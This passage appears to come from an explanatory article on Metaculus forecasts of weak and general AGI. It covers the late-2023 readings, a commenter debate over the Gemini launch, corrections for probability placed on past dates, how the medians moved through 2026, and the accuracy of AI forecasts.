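Many people had expected Gemini to be better than GPT-4. The two commenters discussed a Manifold market in which the chance that Gemini would beat GPT-4 fell from about 80% to about 60% after the announcement. Greenblatt did not think the drop was much of an update, while JWS called it "decent" but objected that the market's criteria seemed to depend on a set of school mathematics problems. Beating GPT-4 is much easier than making a leap that would transform AGI forecasts, so the market's 80% is consistent with Greenblatt's assumption that such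 a leap was unlikely.

JWS replied on 10 December that the asymmetry was a good point, but that people who expected AGI very soon should still update more. The weak AGI forecast gave about a 20% chance of arrival in 2024. If a forecaster with that view had thought that a leap was 25% likely, and that a leap would raise the chance for 2024 to 50%, then the absence of a leap would lower that chance from 20% to 10%.

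Even so large a revision might not change the median, which was March 2026 on about 8 December. The forecaster's median would stay the same if she moved those ten points from 2024 to 2025, because they would still fall before it, but it would be months later if she moved them to the 2030s. No known reading from the days just before the launch shows whether the community's median moved.

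## Where did the forecasts stand at the end of 2023, and how have they held up?

In early December 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave weak AGI an even chance of arriving by March 2026. That month has passed, and the question was still open in the latest known copy. The median forecast for general AI was in the 2030s, so it is too early to judge that forecast.

### The readings around the end of the year

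Only the weak AGI question has a precise forecast on record from between the Gemini launch and early January. On about 8 December, JWS, the commenter who argued with Greenblatt about Gemini, noted that it gave a 13% chance of arrival before December 2023, about 20% in 2024 and about 16% in 2025, with the median in March 2026. If the 20% was spread evenly across 2024, the lower quartile was around August 2024. The upper quartile is unknown.

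For the general AI question, the evidence closest to the end of 2023 is *AI Timeline Prediction Markets*, last updated on 29 January 2024 by AI Impacts, a project that studies expectations about AI. It covers the Metaculus question and two Manifold markets with few traders, and puts their forecasts between 2031 and 2038. The Metaculus median could have been anywhere in that range, though the July figure of October 2031 suggests the early end. The transformative AI question was less than two months old at the end of the year, and its earliest known reading is from July 2025.

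### The 13% on dates already past

No system had qualified by December 2023, so JWS ridiculed the 13% as a forecast of something that had already failed to happen. A simple correction is to delete it and scale the other 87% up to 100%. The chance of weak AGI by the end of 2025 then falls from 49% to 41%:

(49 − 13) / (100 − 13) = 36 / 87 = 41%

The median moves later too. Half of the remaining 87 points is 43.5, so the corrected median is the date when the original curve reaches 13 + 43.5, or 56.5%. The curve would have reached that level around August 2026 at the 2025 pace of 16 points a year, or about January 2027 at half that pace. The headline date was therefore perhaps five to ten months too early. Although the correction moves the median later, it makes 2024 more likely, at 23% instead of 20%, and JWS already thought 20% was far too high.

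Old forecasts could leave a remainder like this. Suppose someone gave a 25% chance in January 2023 that weak AGI would arrive by November, and never updated that forecast. Metaculus would keep the curve unchanged, with a quarter of its probability on dates that had passed. But recency weighting limits the effect. If every outdated forecast had 25% in the past, those forecasts would have needed about half the total weight to produce the 13%. The newest 36 or so forecasts held the other half, so this would have been possible only if few people had forecast recently.

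New forecasts could also have put probability on dates that had already passed, because the slider draws a smooth curve with a tail on each side. If the slider draws a logistic curve (a bell shape with fairly heavy tails), a forecaster who set the median to March 2026 and the 25% date to August 2024 on the day JWS looked would have put about 17% on dates before December 2023, perhaps without noticing.

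Some of the 13% may have been deliberate. Because the answer is the announcement date, a forecaster who suspected that GPT-4 could already pass might have chosen a date in 2023. The 41% is also approximate because rescaling the combined curve is not the same as having each person correct their own. For example, suppose one forecaster gives 30% to the past and 60% to 2024–25, and another with equal weight gives 0% and 20%. Rescaling their average gives 47% for 2024–25, but removing the past and rescaling each curve before averaging gives 53%.

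### Did people forecast the criteria or their own idea of AGI?

JWS thought many forecasters were basing their forecasts on a general feeling about AI. He thought the Turing test and the SAT rule on training data made the chance of weak AGI by early 2026 close to zero. Greenblatt thought the forecast was broadly reasonable but that the question and its title were poor, because the four tasks were not very important or interesting.

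JWS replied that this did not excuse the forecasters, because someone who expects weak AGI soon but doubts that it would meet these particular criteria should give the question a later date. He made one exception, for forecasters who expected a different kind of AI to meet the criteria. But new language models should not have changed those forecasters' predictions much, and the median had fallen by almost 17 years in the year to July 2023, probably because of those models.

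The Turing test is the best place to check his charge. In May, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had called it the hardest of the four tests because it is "the only one that is adversarial". Judges can look for any sign that they are talking to a machine, and ordinary chatbots are easy to identify. For example, a judge can ask how to make a chemical weapon and look for a polite refusal with a safety warning.

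Metaculus users also forecast this test by itself. A December 2024 copy of the question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* shows it closed to new forecasts, with a community forecast of 60% from 791 forecasters. They are unlikely to have confused a named test with AGI in general, so the 60% is evidence against the claim that only a vague idea of AGI could produce a high forecast.

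It does not fully defend the weak AGI forecast, however. A system must pass all four tests, so a 49% chance of passing them all is consistent with a 60% chance of passing the Turing test only if a system that passed the Turing test had an 82% chance of passing the other three. With the corrected 41%, that chance would still have to be 69%. This is a rough check, because the two forecasts come from different groups and perhaps different dates, but both 82% and 69% look high given the SAT rule. JWS was probably right that many people had overlooked that rule, even if he was too dismissive about the Turing test.

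The standard for the Turing test became harder to apply. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) attracted only five forecasters and resolved as "Ambiguous" in March 2025. This did not end the weak AGI question, which requires only a test of the same type, but someone must now judge whether another test is close enough.

### How other forecasts from those months compared

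In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, according to *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall, 2024) in Time magazine. In the previous year's survey, the 50% date was 2060.

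*AI Timelines*, a November 2023 dialogue on the forum LessWrong, compared forecasts of a narrower milestone, AI that could automate 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI gave a median of four years, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40.

| Forecast | What has to arrive | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
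| Metaculus, weak AGI, December 2023 | One system that passes four tests | March 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2023 | AI that can do 99% of remote jobs | about 2027 |
| Metaculus, general AI, January 2024 | One system that passes four harder tests | 2031 to 2038 |
| Cotra, November 2023 | AI that can do 99% of remote jobs | about 2036 |
| AI Impacts survey, autumn 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
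| Erdil, November 2023 | AI that can do 99% of remote jobs | about 2063 |
| Superforecasters, June to October 2022 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees that AGI exists | about 2070 |

Much of the gap between Metaculus and the researchers comes from their definitions. A machine could pass the weak AGI tests and still be unable to do a plumber's job or a week of an accountant's work. The survey's "every task" includes both, and the machine must do them at a lower cost than a person. The researchers gave dates of 2028 for a machine to produce a Top 40 song and 2029 for a *New York Times* bestseller, almost two decades before their date for every task.

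But definitions can't explain the whole spread, because Kokotajlo and Erdil were answering the same question and their medians were 36 years apart. The researchers behind the survey average also disagreed widely. Henshall notes that 10% of them thought AGI as likely as not by 2030, while 18% expected it after 2100. The 31 superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-term political questions, gave AGI only a 1% chance by 2030. They answered before ChatGPT came out, so their forecast is not directly comparable with one from late 2023.

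### Where the medians went next

The later figures come from dated copies of the two questions' pages and from lists of related questions on Metaculus. The most recent weak AGI figure comes from another Metaculus list, copied sometime between late July and late October 2026.

| Reading | Weak AGI median (interquartile range) | General AI median (interquartile range) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
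| About 8 December 2023 | March 2026 | no known reading | JWS |
| February 2025 | no known reading | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | *When will the first general AI system be devised* |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) | no known reading | Anthony |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | no known reading | Anthony |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | Anthony |
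| 15 March 2026 | no known reading | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | Metaculus |
| July to October 2026 | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | Metaculus |
| December 2026 | no known reading | 15 April 2030 | *When will the first general AI system be devised* |

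In every known reading from December 2023 to June 2026, the median forecast for weak AGI was 20 to 27 months away, so the forecast date moved later almost as fast as time passed. In the latest reading, it was only 10 to 13 months away. If that reading is from late October, its 25% date of 23 September 2026 had already passed, and more than a quarter of the forecast's probability was again on dates in the past.

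The median forecast for general AI was April 2030 in February 2025, slipped to 2033 by October 2025, and returned to April 2030 in December 2026. Most of the return happened after 20 June 2026, when the median fell by almost three years in less than six months.

This large move may have happened without most forecasters changing their minds. The question had about 1,900 forecasters in both June and December, so the net increase was below 100. If the recency weighting formula was unchanged, the newest 100 forecasts held about 70% of the weight, so fewer than 100 newcomers, or a similar number of returning users, could have caused most of the move.

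### Which criteria current systems meet

By one count, AI systems have met three of the four weak AGI criteria, all but the Atari game. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

Mollick's count is generous because it combines three models instead of using one unified system, and ignores the limit on SAT training data. The claim that GPT-3 passed the Winograd test is also doubtful, since even GPT-4 scored below 90%. A current model would probably pass both that test and a new enough SAT exam easily. But no single system has a documented result on all four tests, including *Montezuma's Revenge* within the time limit.

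On the general AI question, the two written tests are probably no longer the obstacle. Models have scored above 90% on MMLU since 2024, without the elaborate voting method that Google used for Gemini Ultra. No recent APPS score is known, but APPS problems are short exercises compared with the week-long programming tasks that AI systems can now complete, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

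Robotics has improved quickly from a low base. Clark describes a set of tasks Anthropic used to test whether its Claude models could get a four-legged robot to act intelligently. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do them at all, and people working with the model took 181 minutes to complete the set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one of the tasks by itself in under ten minutes, failing only to reposition a ball properly.

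In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) also had language models control a robotic arm and a simulated humanoid, with commands that ranged from single motor movements to high-level instructions. An arm is closer to what the model car task requires, but no general system is known to have assembled a detailed 1:8 scale car from its instructions, and none is known to have passed the two-hour Turing test.

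### How accurate Metaculus has been on AI

So far, JWS's forecast for weak AGI by the end of 2025 has been closer than the community's. A common measure of error squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is zero if the event didn't happen. The community's 49% scores 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, and the corrected 41% scores 0.17. A 1% forecast scores 0.0001. But this is one event, and events given a 50% chance should often fail to happen. Metaculus could also still decide that a system announced before 2026 qualifies.

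In larger samples, Metaculus forecasts about AI have generally beaten chance but scored below the site's average. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. About 70% of these did better than a forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions on the site with numerical or date answers (higher is better). Metaculus found the same pattern in its own analysis of 152 resolved AI questions.

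Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors largely cancelled out, so there was no overall bias. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far off, as the true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th percentiles.

These results are only a loose guide to the AGI questions. The analysis used the Metaculus Prediction, not the community prediction. Accuracy didn't fall noticeably as the time to the answer grew from under a year to about two years, but AGI forecasts can cover decades. AI Impacts also raises a problem specific to this subject. Some people think human-level AI could cause human extinction, and traders in a market can't be paid for correctly predicting an event that prevents the payout.

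More recent evidence suggests that forecasters have generally underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a separate survey with more accurate forecasts, in which the median was mostly right on five tests related to AI research.

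Todd's finding seems to conflict with the median forecast for weak AGI, which kept moving later while AI advanced faster than most people expected. The question's criteria can explain much of this, since faster progress does not ensure that anyone will run the required tests.
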